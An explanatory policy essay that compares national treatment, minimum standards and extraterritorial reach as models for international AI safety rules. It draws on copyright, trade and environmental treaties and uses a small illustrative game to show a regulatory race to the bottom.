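# National treatment, minimum standards or extraterritorial reach: three models for international AI safety rules

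## How a safety rule crosses a border, and why countries might undercut each other

An AI safety rule is a legal duty on companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to report serious accidents to a regulator. The debate centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Very few countries build them. The United States and China together developed nearly nine in ten of the "notable" models, a somewhat broader group, that appeared in 2024, according to figures reproduced in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But people everywhere use the models and might be harmed by them. As the same report notes, a system built in one country often operates in others and may do its damage there. A government that wants to protect its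 residents therefore has to deal with companies and laws beyond its own border, and international law and practice offer three models for doing so.

### The three models

National treatment is a duty to treat foreigners no less favourably than one's own nationals. It is the central principle of the Berne Convention, the 1886 copyright treaty. If a publisher in Japan prints a Brazilian novelist's book without permission, the novelist has the same rights in a Japanese court as a Japanese novelist would. The *Summary of the Berne Convention* by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the treaty, lists national treatment first among the basic principles. The principle does not set the level of protection or regulation. A country's copyright law may be strong or weak, provided that it protects foreigners no less than the country's own citizens.

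A minimum standard, or floor, is a level of regulation that every member of an agreement must meet and may exceed. The usual example is TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, which binds members of the World Trade Organization. A member can protect a film for 50 or 70 years after its release, but not for only 30. TRIPS narrowed governments' freedom to choose their own level of protection. Earlier treaties had let them choose a level that suited their stage of development as long as they secured national treatment, according to WIPO's *Advice on Flexibilities under the TRIPS Agreement*.

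Extraterritorial reach means applying a country's law to conduct or companies abroad because they serve its market or affect people within its borders. The European Union's privacy law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) or GDPR, covers companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, or monitor what people do there. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, gives the example of an American start-up with a city-map app for tourists in New York, San Francisco, Toronto, Paris and Rome. Because the app serves people in Paris and Rome, the GDPR governs what the start-up does with their location data. The GDPR does not cover an Australian news service that sells only to customers in Australia, even when a subscriber reads it on holiday in Germany. The EU needed no other government's consent to write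 the law this way, whereas both treaties bind only the states that join them.

Existing agreements and laws combine these models. In its current text, *The Berne Convention* (1971) gives foreign authors the rights that local law gives nationals, plus "the rights specially granted by this Convention". Those include an exclusive right to authorise translations and, as a general rule, protection until 50 years after the author's death, so Berne sets minimum standards as well as requiring national treatment. TRIPS also requires national treatment, which WIPO describes as linked to minimum standards in every area the agreement covers. The EU combines the GDPR's extraterritorial reach with a reward for countries that adopt similar law. Once the European Commission finds a country's privacy protection adequate, companies can send personal data there from the EU without further safeguards. For a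 country that wants this benefit, the GDPR works rather like a minimum standard that it can choose to meet. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page lists Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the countries that have qualified. Brazil and the EU recognised each other's regimes in January 2026, as Kanstinger (2026) reports in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*.

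### A race in numbers

A government may think a safety rule is worthwhile but hesitate to adopt it alone, for fear of losing business to countries with laxer rules. When countries weaken rules or decline to adopt them for this reason, the result is called a race to the bottom. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay from United Nations University, warns of such a race in AI. It says developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work to another, but it names no developer that has done so.

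A small game with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Two countries, A and B, each choose between a strict safety rule and a lax one. A strict rule lowers the adopting country's payoff by 1 but prevents 3 in harm to each country, since accidents and misuse cross borders. If only one country is strict, it loses business worth 4 to the other. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

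| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| **A lax** | 7, −2 | 0, 0 |

When both countries are strict, each gains 3 from its own rule and 3 from its neighbour's, and loses 1 by being strict, for a total of 5. If A goes lax while B stays strict, A still gains 3 from B's rule, loses nothing and picks up business worth 4, for a total of 7. B gains 3 from its own rule but loses 1 by being strict and 4 in business, ending at −2. Going lax is therefore better for A whether B is strict (7 against 5) or lax (0 against −2). The same reasoning applies to B, so both go lax and end with 0, although each would have had 5 if both had stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

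If no business moved, there would be no dilemma. A lone strict country would get 2 and its lax neighbour 3, so each country would choose to be strict whatever the other did. It would get 5 rather than 3 if the other were strict, and 2 rather than 0 if the other were lax. In general, a country prefers to be strict whenever *b* − *c* is greater than *m*, where *b* is the harm that its rule spares it, *c* is the cost of the rule and *m* is the business that leaves a lone strict country. Here *b* − *c* is 2 and *m* is 4, so each country prefers to be lax.

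Free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' rules without bearing the cost of one's own, produces the same bad outcome even if no business moves. Suppose that companies cannot relocate but the strict rule costs 4 instead of 1. If both countries adopt it, each still comes out ahead by 2. But each country's own rule brings it a benefit of only 3 for a cost of 4, so each would rather leave regulation to the other. A free-riding government is not worried about losing companies. It does not want to pay for safety that largely benefits someone else, so a measure that stops firms from moving will not change its decision.

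Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, distinguishes cross-border harm from a race to lower standards in the case of pollution in the United States. A state could keep its own air clean and still encourage factories to build tall chimneys near the border, so that the smoke falls on its neighbour. States could also compete to attract factories by lowering their standards, even if no smoke crossed a boundary. The AI game above involves both problems, since the harm crosses borders and business moves between countries.

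Revesz doubts that the race to the bottom is a general problem. He argues that competition among sellers of ordinary goods is usually desirable, so anyone who thinks competition among states for firms is destructive should explain why it differs. He relies on a model by the economists Oates and Schwab, in which each jurisdiction tightens its environmental standard until the value of slightly cleaner air equals the wages it would cost. The resulting standard is the best one for society as a whole. But the model assumes that no pollution crosses boundaries, which fits AI badly. It also assumes that jurisdictions have no reason to tax capital above the cost of the services they provide to it. Revesz concedes that jurisdictions that do tax capital above that cost make their standards too lax, to attract more capital to tax, and that those that subsidise capital make them too strict.

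Another of his objections applies more easily to AI. If a minimum standard forces a state to tighten its environmental rules, the state can win back industry by relaxing its worker safety rules. Countries with a common duty to test frontier models could likewise compete on liability law, energy prices or tax.

The American evidence partly supports each side. Engel replied that the sceptics' case for efficient competition had little empirical basis. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. They found robust evidence that, as the race theory predicts, states follow laxer competitors down more readily than stricter ones up. Because federal standards applied throughout, this suggests that minimum standards did not end the competition and that states competed partly through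 enforcement.

### What each model does to the game

National treatment, understood as equal treatment of companies, changes none of the numbers in the table. If A chooses lax rules, it must apply them equally to B's developers and its own, but it can still get the 7.

A minimum standard removes the lax option. If both countries are members and comply, the only remaining outcome is the one where each gets 5. A minimum standard also addresses free-riding. In the version where the rule costs 4, it secures a payoff of 2 for each country, which neither would have reached alone. Its weakness is that business can still move to a third country that stays out of the agreement.

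Extraterritorial reach changes *m*. If A applies its strict rule to everyone who sells in A, a developer that relocates to B gains less by leaving, because it must still obey the rule for its customers in A. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules spread beyond the EU, similarly argues that a wider territorial scope in effect enlarges the market that a rule covers. In the game, A has to reduce the loss from 4 to below 2, so it must keep more than half of the business that would otherwise leave. A country with a large market might manage that, but a small one probably would not.

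Several countries could pool their markets. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma" in which states skimp on verifying that their AI is safe to avoid falling behind. It proposes that a coalition of democracies make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards. Extraterritorial reach is less effective against free-riding, where *m* is zero from the start. It would still require B's exporters to follow A's rule, which would prevent some of the harm that B's government was willing to tolerate.

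Companies make choices too, although the table treats them as something that countries win or lose. In a 2025 article for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which a company can comply with a rule, evade it or leave the market, and the regulator can respond to evasion by extending its law abroad. They cite Google and Meta, which left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Extraterritorial reach therefore works only while a market is worth more to a company than the cost of complying. They consider both a worldwide agreement and a global spread of EU rules unlikely in the short to medium term, and expect countries to act independently on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data while cooperating selectively on others.

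Extraterritorial reach also requires a connection to the country making the rule, normally a sale or a service, and frontier models can do important work without either. One example is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside its own company without offering it to customers. Developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the gap in regulating internal use to an assumption that AI laws inherited from product regulation, that duties begin when a product enters the market. Another example is an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so a user in country A may have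 no supplier whom A could hold responsible.

### Equal treatment for whom?

Copyright treaties give rights to foreigners, but safety rules put duties on developers and protect possible victims, many of whom live abroad. Anyone who proposes extending national treatment from copyright to AI safety therefore has to say which foreigners, developers or possible victims, should be treated the same as nationals.

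If national treatment means treating foreign and domestic developers equally, a country that sets no safety requirements for its own companies can comply fully by setting none for foreign ones, which makes nobody safer. Equal treatment would still prevent a government from using safety as a pretext to favour its own companies, for instance by requiring costly tests only for foreign models.

Environmental law has precedents for protecting people harmed from across a border. nordics.info's *The 1974 Nordic Environmental Protection Convention* quotes a proposal from the records of the Nordic Council's 1972 session. It called on the Council to recommend to the governments of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden a convention that would put neighbours' environmental interests on a par with national ones. Under the resulting treaty, *The Nordic Environmental Protection Convention (and Protocol)*,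 an authority deciding whether to permit a polluting activity must count nuisance in another member state as though it occurred at home. The UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 32* applies a similar idea to remedies. People who suffer or are threatened with significant harm from activities across a border can go to the courts of the country where the harm began, without discrimination by nationality, residence or the place of the damage.

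Equality for victims would require both governments in the game to count harm abroad as well as harm at home. Each strict rule spares 3 in harm at home and 3 abroad, so a government would weigh 6 against the rule's cost of 1 and the lost business of 4, and would choose strictness whatever its neighbour did. It would also choose strictness in the free-riding version, where it would weigh 6 against 4. But the payoffs would not change. A lone strict country would still end at −2, so its government would be accepting a real loss to protect people who cannot vote for it, and would be as tempted as before to break the promise. The duty would also do little for foreigners if a government ignored the same harm at home.

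The reversal affects minimum standards more than extraterritorial reach. A minimum standard in copyright sets the least that a foreign author can claim, while one in safety would set the least that a government must demand of its own companies, which have a strong incentive to keep it low. The GDPR needs no such adaptation, because it already imposes duties on companies to protect people they might harm. But when a company has no base in the EU, the GDPR protects only people who are in the EU.

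## The case for national treatment

### How the Berne Convention works

When a Brazilian novelist sues a Japanese publisher for pirating her book, the Japanese court applies Japanese copyright law. Under Article 5 of the current text of WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, Japanese law determines how far her protection extends and what remedies she can seek, apart from the treaty's own minimum rights. Member states may not make a foreign author's rights depend on formalities, so she does not need to have registered the book anywhere. Her protection also does not depend on whether Brazil protects the book, a principle WIPO calls the independence of protection.

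The length of protection is an exception. If one country protects books for 70 years after the author's death and another for 50, a book first published in the second country gets only 50 years in the first, unless the first country's law provides otherwise. Similarly, some countries give artists a royalty when their paintings are resold, but an artist can claim it abroad only if the artist's own country grants it too. Both are forms of reciprocity, which means granting foreigners a benefit only if their country grants the same in return.

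The original treaty relied much more on the law of the author's home country. Under the *Berne Convention, 1886*, which ten countries signed, authors had to complete the formalities of the country where they first published, and their protection abroad could not outlast their protection at home. A foreign court could ask for a certificate from the home authorities showing that the author had complied. An author who failed to register at home when the law there required it could therefore lose protection in every other member country.

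Neither version regulates how a country treats its own authors. Under the current text, domestic law governs a work's protection in its country of origin, so a government could give its own novelists fewer rights than it must give foreign ones.

### Why countries join

When a country gives foreigners equal rights, its residents have to pay monopoly prices for foreign books and inventions that they could otherwise copy. In *The Political Economy of Intellectual Property Treaties*, Scotchmer (2002) worked out when a country gains from exchanging these rights with others.

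Scotchmer starts with the total value that an invention would create for consumers if competing firms sold it at cost. When a single owner sets the price, consumers keep only a share of that value, which she calls *m* (unrelated to the lost business in the game between countries A and B). The owner takes another part as profit, and the rest is lost because some people who would have bought the product at the lower price go without. Before a country protects foreign inventors, its consumers get the full value of every foreign invention. Afterwards they get only the share *m*, so a country that acts alone gains only if the number of foreign inventions rises by a factor of more than 1/*m*.

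If *m* is 0.5, foreign invention has to more than double for a country to gain from protecting it. A country that freely copies 100 foreign inventions worth 1 each gets a value of 100. With protection, each is worth only 0.5 to its consumers, so they need more than 200 inventions to be better off. A very large market might conceivably attract that much extra research. Protection in a small market adds so little to the income of the world's inventors that it hardly affects how much they invent, so a small country does better by continuing to copy.

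Reciprocity changes the choice because the country's inventors can then earn profits abroad. Suppose that an invention is worth 1 to consumers in a small country and 49 to consumers in the rest of the world, and that a monopolist captures a quarter of this value as profit. If protection leaves the number of inventions unchanged, the small country loses 50 by protecting the 100 foreign inventions it used to copy. But each of its own inventions earns 12.25 abroad, so it gains from joining once it has five inventions, since four would earn only 49. Scotchmer concludes that even small countries may agree to national treatment when their own privileges abroad depend on it. Where the profits are too small, other countries have to offer something more, such as trade concessions.

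Members of the Berne Convention give each other equal treatment even when their laws differ. Governments have sometimes asked for more in fields that the treaties did not cover. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created a special form of protection for chip designs, but covered foreign designers only if their own countries passed very similar laws. Scotchmer describes the European Union's 1996 database directive as retaliation. It required member states to protect databases beyond existing copyright law, and under its preamble outsiders received this protection only if their countries enacted similar laws.

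These conditions replaced national treatment with reciprocity. A country with no chip law had to change its law to get protection for its designers in the United States. Promising to treat Americans like its own citizens was not enough, because its own citizens had no rights in chip designs either. The chip act would be a closer precedent than Berne for a government that wants other countries to copy its AI safety rules.

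### Equal treatment of developers

National treatment, in the trade-law sense, is a promise to treat foreign developers no worse than domestic ones. It requires little of a government. Negotiators need not agree on which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them or how much risk is acceptable, and no country has to adopt a rule that its legislature opposes. An agreement that requires so little can attract many members, as the Berne Convention and its 1883 counterpart for patents, the Paris Convention, eventually did.

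National treatment also lets countries try different rules. One country could require tests before release, another could rely on reports of accidents, and a third could make developers pay for the harm they cause. Regulators do not yet know which of these works best for frontier models, and adopting a common rule too early might commit every country to the same mistake. Countries can also be as strict as they like under national treatment. The Berne Convention expressly preserves each government's right to control or prohibit the circulation of any work, and a similar AI treaty would let a country ban a whole class of models, provided that it banned its own as well.

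The other advantage is that equal treatment makes it harder to pass off protectionism as safety. Without it, few outsiders could tell whether a test imposed on foreign models was necessary. Geng and Saggi (2015), in *Is there a case for non-discrimination*, cite the economist Horn's argument that governments can easily subvert a trade agreement without a national treatment clause, because they have an incentive to favour domestic firms. They also cite Lerner's finding that discrimination against foreign patent applicants was common in the mid-nineteenth century. Foreigners paid higher fees, for example, and received shorter patents.

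Geng and Saggi are sceptical about the benefits of national treatment for patents. In their model, governments left to themselves give foreign firms weaker protection than domestic ones because they do not care about foreigners' profits. When trade is free, this discrimination does no overall damage. Suppose two equally large countries each protect their own firms for 12 years and foreign firms for 8, and under national treatment each would protect all firms for 10. A firm gets 20 years of protection across the two markets either way. When there are barriers to trade, national treatment reduces the reward for inventing. If a year of protection abroad is worth half as much as a year at home, a firm gets the equivalent of 16 years under discrimination (12 plus half of 8) and 15 under national treatment (10 plus half of 10).

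This offsetting works less well for safety. If two countries each tested only the other's models, their developers might bear about the same total cost as under equal rules. But each model would go untested in the country where it was built, and the developer may use it internally there long before selling it abroad. Equal treatment would at least require a government that tests foreign models to test domestic ones too.

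A promise of national treatment is harder to enforce than to write down. TRIPS requires national treatment for patents, yet Geng and Saggi report evidence that World Trade Organization members still discriminate. Webster and colleagues found that the European and Japanese patent offices were more likely to grant patents to domestic applicants than to foreign ones, other things being equal. In Canada, Mai and Stoyanov found that domestic firms were substantially more likely to win in court when their opponent was foreign. AI regulators would have as much discretion in judging safety tests as these patent offices and courts have in their decisions.

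A rule can also favour domestic companies without mentioning nationality. If a safety duty applies only to the largest models, and all the domestic developers build smaller ones, only foreign developers have to comply. American officials have made this kind of complaint about EU digital rules. The threshold may still have a good safety reason, since the largest models may well be the most dangerous. A treaty would need some way to distinguish thresholds set for safety from those set to exempt a government's own companies.

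### Mutual recognition is a different promise

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's approval or test result as satisfying its own rule. Suppose countries A and B both require developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. National treatment lets a developer from B take A's test on the same terms as a developer from A, while mutual recognition means A accepts the result of B's test instead of repeating it. The certificates in the 1886 Berne text worked somewhat like this, since a foreign court could rely on the home authorities' word that an author had completed the formalities in the home country.

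Under national treatment, a developer that sells in 20 countries could face 20 separate tests, each applied equally to domestic and foreign developers. Mutual recognition would avoid this repetition, but each government would then depend on the quality of the others' testing, and developers might seek approval wherever it was easiest to get. If country B's test were more lenient than country A's, A's own developers would also be at a disadvantage to their competitors from B. National treatment allows a country to disadvantage its own developers because it only forbids treating foreign ones worse.

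Mutual recognition also leaves open whose safety testers must consider. Country A could accept a certificate from country B even if B's testers had considered only the danger to people in B.

### Equal weight for foreign victims

The second way to apply national treatment to AI safety would protect people abroad whom a model might harm. The Nordic countries tried something similar for pollution with the 1974 Nordic Environmental Protection Convention. One of the places they had in mind was the Iddefjord, which Norway and Sweden share. *Making a model* (Buns, 2022), a history of the convention, describes how pulp and paper mills in the Norwegian town of Halden discharged untreated sewage into the fjord for decades, until the aquatic ecosystem collapsed.

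The convention required an authority to count nuisance in another member state as though it occurred at home, and it provided procedures for using this rule. Under *The Nordic Environmental Protection Convention (and Protocol)*, a Swede affected by a Norwegian mill could challenge its permit before the Norwegian authorities, appeal against their decision and seek compensation on the same terms as a Norwegian. Each country also had to appoint an agency to look after its environmental interests in the others. If a Norwegian authority found that a project might cause significant nuisance in Sweden, it had to send the Swedish agency the case documents, at least where Norwegian law required public notice. The Swedish agency could give its opinion and ask for more technical details. It could also bring proceedings in Norway if Norwegian law let a comparable domestic body do so.

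For AI, the same arrangement might entitle a Kenyan agency to see the safety documents for an American model before an American regulator approved it, and let Kenyans harmed by the model sue in American courts on the same terms as Americans. The Nordic convention's protocol required officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and AI developers would demand the same protection.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, recommended similar principles to its members three years later. Its *Recommendation of the Council for the Implementation of a Regime* (1977) advises a country where pollution originates to treat foreign victims at least as well as domestic victims in comparable circumstances. Foreign victims should be able to use the same procedures to prevent the pollution, reduce it or obtain compensation. Where domestic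 environmental groups can go to court, similar groups from the affected country should be able to as well.

But the OECD's recommendation is not legally binding, and it suggests that countries might apply the principles only "on the basis of reciprocity". It also presents equal treatment partly as a temporary measure. Countries are to stop discriminating between domestic and cross-border pollution while they work towards more compatible policies and closer environmental standards, so the OECD evidently did not expect equal treatment to be enough by itself.

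The Nordic convention was disappointing too. According to Buns, it had hardly any practical effect within the region. Six years after it came into force, officials were not following its principles, and most did not know them. One reason was that the countries' environmental agencies already worked together. Another was that the governments had mainly wanted a model for the rest of Europe, because much of the acid rain falling on Norway and Sweden came from Britain and West Germany. If those two countries had accepted equal access to their courts, Scandinavians could have sued the polluters there.

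The polluting countries resisted when the OECD negotiated its first recommendation on cross-border pollution in 1974. Britain opposed equal access, West Germany rejected any legally binding wording on compensation for foreigners, and Spain raised concerns about national sovereignty. The final text reduced equal access to an "equal right of hearing". According to Buns, this let each country's courts decide whether to give foreigners the same rights.

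Scotchmer's reasoning helps explain the resistance. Small countries joined the copyright and patent treaties because they received something valuable in exchange for protecting foreigners. Norway could offer equal treatment to British victims of Norwegian air pollution, but Britain had little use for the offer because most of the pollution blew from Britain to Norway.

AI has a similar imbalance. An agreement on equal treatment for victims would protect a country without frontier developers, but that country has no dangerous models of its own to restrain in return. The United States and China are better placed to exchange such promises, since each builds frontier models that could harm people in the other. Other countries would probably have to offer something else, such as access to their markets. They would gain little from a promise of equal treatment for developers, because they have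 few developers to benefit from it abroad.

### When the law itself is weak

The main objection to national treatment is that it does not strengthen weak laws. Article 2 of the *Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property* gives foreigners the advantages that a country's law grants its own nationals, in addition to the rights specially provided by the convention. If a country does not allow patents on medicines, a foreign drug company cannot use this article to demand one. Geng and Saggi say that the United States and, to a lesser extent, the EU pushed for TRIPS largely because countries such as Brazil, China and India offered little or no intellectual property protection even to their own firms.

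The objection is hard to answer when national treatment is applied to AI developers, because a country with no safety rules already complies. Berne also leaves the country of origin free to decide how it protects domestic works, and the same freedom would cause further trouble in AI. A government's neglect of its own writers matters little to foreign authors, but a frontier model can endanger people everywhere, and the government best able to supervise its construction is the one where the developer builds it.

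Equal treatment of victims offers a better reply because it requires a government to count harm to people abroad. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. If a possible AI accident threatened everyone equally, an American regulator that considered only Americans would ignore about 96 per cent of the expected harm. Suppose a safety test costs $500 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm to Americans. That regulator would reject it. If the regulator valued people everywhere equally, it would count $2.5 billion of expected harm prevented, and the test would be well worth the cost. A treaty requiring equal treatment of victims could therefore lead a government to adopt a stricter rule without setting a common standard.

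The treaty would have to cover most of the world to have such a large effect, because its members would owe equal treatment only to one another's residents. The effect would also depend on how seriously the government took the danger at home, since giving foreigners equal weight does not correct a mistaken estimate of the risk. A regulator that valued the expected harm to Americans at $1 million, because it thought an accident very unlikely, would arrive at only $25 million for the whole world and still reject the test.

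The Nordic rule also applies only when an authority is deciding whether to permit an activity. Factories and power stations commonly need permits, but many countries let developers release an AI model without one, so no official there would have to consider the harm abroad. Foreign victims could still sue afterwards, with the same rights as local victims, but they would get nothing if local law did not hold developers liable for the accident.

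## The case for minimum standards

### How TRIPS builds a floor

A country that bars everyone from patenting medicines can satisfy national treatment, but it breaches TRIPS. Article 27 of the agreement requires members to offer patents in all fields of technology, with a few exceptions such as surgical methods. Article 33 requires those patents to last at least 20 years from the date of application.

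TRIPS sets minimums for other rights too. For example, members must protect industrial designs for at least 10 years and let owners renew trademarks indefinitely. Under Article 1, members may give more protection than the agreement requires and may choose how to write the rules into their own law. Article 9 applies the main copyright rules of the Berne Convention to all WTO members, including any that never joined Berne. It leaves out moral rights, such as an author's right to be named and to object to distortions of the work.

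National treatment, in Article 3, applies in addition to these minimums. Article 4 adds most-favoured-nation treatment, which requires a member that gives an advantage to the nationals of one country to give it to the nationals of all members. If Australia gave American inventors 25-year patents and everyone else, including Australians, 20-year patents, it would satisfy national treatment because no foreigner would be worse off than an Australian, but it would breach Article 4 because Brazilians would be worse off than Americans.

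Part III deals with enforcement. Owners of these rights must be able to sue, obtain evidence and get effective remedies, and members must provide criminal penalties at least for deliberate counterfeiting and piracy on a commercial scale. But under Article 41, members need not create special courts or favour intellectual property over other law when they allocate resources. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can use the WTO's ordinary procedure for trade disputes (Article 64).

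Poorer countries got more time to comply. The Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement* (1994) gives 1 January 1995 as the date the agreement came into force. Under Articles 65 and 66, rich countries had to comply by 1996 and developing countries by 2000, or 2005 for patents on products, such as medicines, that had not been patentable there. The least developed countries had until 2006 and could ask for extensions. The delays did not cover national treatment or most-favoured-nation treatment, and developing countries could not use the extra years to weaken their laws.

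### Why reluctant countries accepted it

Countries that gained from copying foreign inventions accepted these rules because they came with a trade deal. According to a note by UPOV, the international organisation for plant variety rights, TRIPS is an integral part of the agreement that established the WTO, and it binds every member. A country therefore could not join the WTO without accepting the patent rules. Article 72 of TRIPS also stops members from opting out of individual provisions unless the others consent.

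Suppose stronger patents would cost a country 30 in higher prices, while better access to foreign markets would be worth 50. The country would refuse the patent rules alone, but it would gain 20 by accepting both as a package. The package also changes domestic politics by giving exporters who never cared about patent law a reason to support stronger patents.

The tie still matters after a country has joined. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade agreements with human rights treaties. WTO members exchange concessions, so when one member breaks its promises, the others lose something they bargained for and have a reason to bring a case. Governments lose nothing comparable when another country violates the rights of its own citizens. AI safety is closer to trade, since a country that neglects its duties endangers the others.

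Grossman and Lai (2002) report in *International Protection of Intellectual Property* that many developing countries believed their more powerful trading partners had forced TRIPS on them. A government that signs under pressure may do as little as it can to carry out the agreement, and TRIPS left members considerable freedom over how much to spend on enforcement.

### Removing the option to undercut

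In the game between countries A and B, a minimum standard was the only model that removed the option of lax rules. As long as both countries belong to the agreement and comply with it, a developer cannot win concessions from one government by threatening to move to the other.

A minimum standard also places the duty on the government best able to carry it out. The country where a developer works can inspect the developer's offices and data centres, question its staff and order it to stop. It can do so whether the developer sells the model, uses it only internally or plans to publish its parameters.

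Unlike equal treatment of victims, a minimum standard does not depend on each government's own view of the danger. A regulator that thought an accident very unlikely would still have to require the agreed tests.

Biosecurity lawyers make a similar case about companies that manufacture DNA to order, which could unknowingly supply someone building a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that unregulated suppliers anywhere can become safe havens, so every country should have to make its suppliers screen orders. Frontier AI is easier to regulate in one way, since an agreement among the few countries that build the most capable models would cover most of the danger for now. But the agreement would have to include nearly all of those countries, or developers could move to one that hadn't joined.

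### Certifying countries

The most detailed plan for minimum AI standards is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It proposes an International AI Organization that would set the standards and certify countries, leaving each government to supervise its own companies. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could reliably enforce them. This second condition addresses the competition through enforcement that Konisky and Woods found among American states.

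The standards might require governments to license each frontier model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing power, the companies that train such models, and the large data centres where they do it. A data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed company, so a developer that avoided the regulator would have trouble finding somewhere to train its model.

Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to join. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, which might include a car designed with the help of a model trained there. They could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified countries. The proposal therefore backs a minimum standard with a market-access condition, a rule that admits a product only if it or its home country meets a stated standard. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban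 a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country does not meet international standards for overseeing them.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of this, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and destroy their planes. An AI developer, by contrast, might suffer much less than the public from an accident with its model.

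Governments often leave it to others to punish a country that breaks an agreement, since they lose trade by doing so themselves. The proposal would therefore make restricting trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with one would risk losing its own certificate. This makes the agreement stronger but also more brittle. If a very large market left, the remaining members would have to cut off trade with it or give up the rule, and Trager and colleagues accept that its departure could lead others to leave in turn.

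The proposal also includes an alternative to the long transition periods in TRIPS. A country that was slow to protect patents cost foreign companies some revenue, but one with ten years' grace on AI safety could become a refuge for developers avoiding the rules. The international organisation would instead offer to monitor companies for governments that could not afford their own inspectors, so poorer countries could meet the standard without a long delay.

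Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But governments may comply with trade treaties more readily because they want the trade. If so, attaching trade penalties to a safety treaty would help less than the finding suggests.

A more serious difficulty is that trade pressure would have to work in the opposite direction from TRIPS. In the TRIPS negotiations, the countries that wanted strong patents had large markets that others were eager to enter. With frontier models, the countries whose developers most need supervision are the United States and China, which have large markets of their own. Smaller economies could threaten to exclude American and Chinese AI, but they would lose access to the best models if they carried out the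 threat. Trade restrictions look more useful for bringing in third countries after the United States and China have agreed on a standard.

Security concerns would complicate that agreement. Article 73 of TRIPS lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Either government could make this claim about almost any information on a frontier model. Trager and colleagues try to avoid the problem by excluding military and intelligence systems and by leaving each country to inspect its own companies, so that rivals learn fewer technical secrets.

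### A conditional treaty and a narrow core

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a treaty of their own. It would set a compute threshold, so that special rules apply to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. Auditors would examine each such model, its developer's protection against theft and how the developer manages risk. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because work could continue as long as the institutes were satisfied.

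The power to pause goes well beyond TRIPS, which lets each government apply the rules through its own courts and officials. It would also require the institutes to make difficult judgements. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also discuss Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test of dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be unable to help an amateur make a virus.

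A treaty would therefore have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would convince the public, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with access to the model could make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals the review also covers, would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. A model with unclear evidence would go ahead under the first approach but have to wait under the second. If the treaty did not settle this, two countries could both accept it and still disagree on almost every important case.

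The proposals also differ on which models to cover. Miotti and Wasil suggest a threshold of 10²¹ calculations, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that might pose a systemic risk.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a July paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a much higher threshold. Its binding rules would apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and have shown abilities well beyond earlier models. The top of that range is a million times Miotti and Wasil's figure. The rules would cover only loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and accident reports, and would otherwise regulate AI as they liked.

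Stauffacher takes this structure from the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other banking regulation to each country. Keeping the core small should make agreement easier, because a government gives up little by promising not to endanger everyone. Since the threshold depends on what a model can do, it would apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers.

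Countries without frontier developers would still want something in return, and Stauffacher thinks no binding agreement will win broad support unless it gives them access to AI. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined restrictions on weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries believe the nuclear powers did not keep their side of that bargain. Stauffacher recommends funding shared regional computing centres and open models that countries can adapt to their own languages and needs.

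Sharing models would serve the purpose that trade concessions served in TRIPS, but it is in tension with the safety rules. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no government can withdraw them from everyone who has a copy. Countries could therefore share only models that testers considered safe to publish, and these might be less capable than the most advanced ones. Countries hoping for the best technology could be disappointed.

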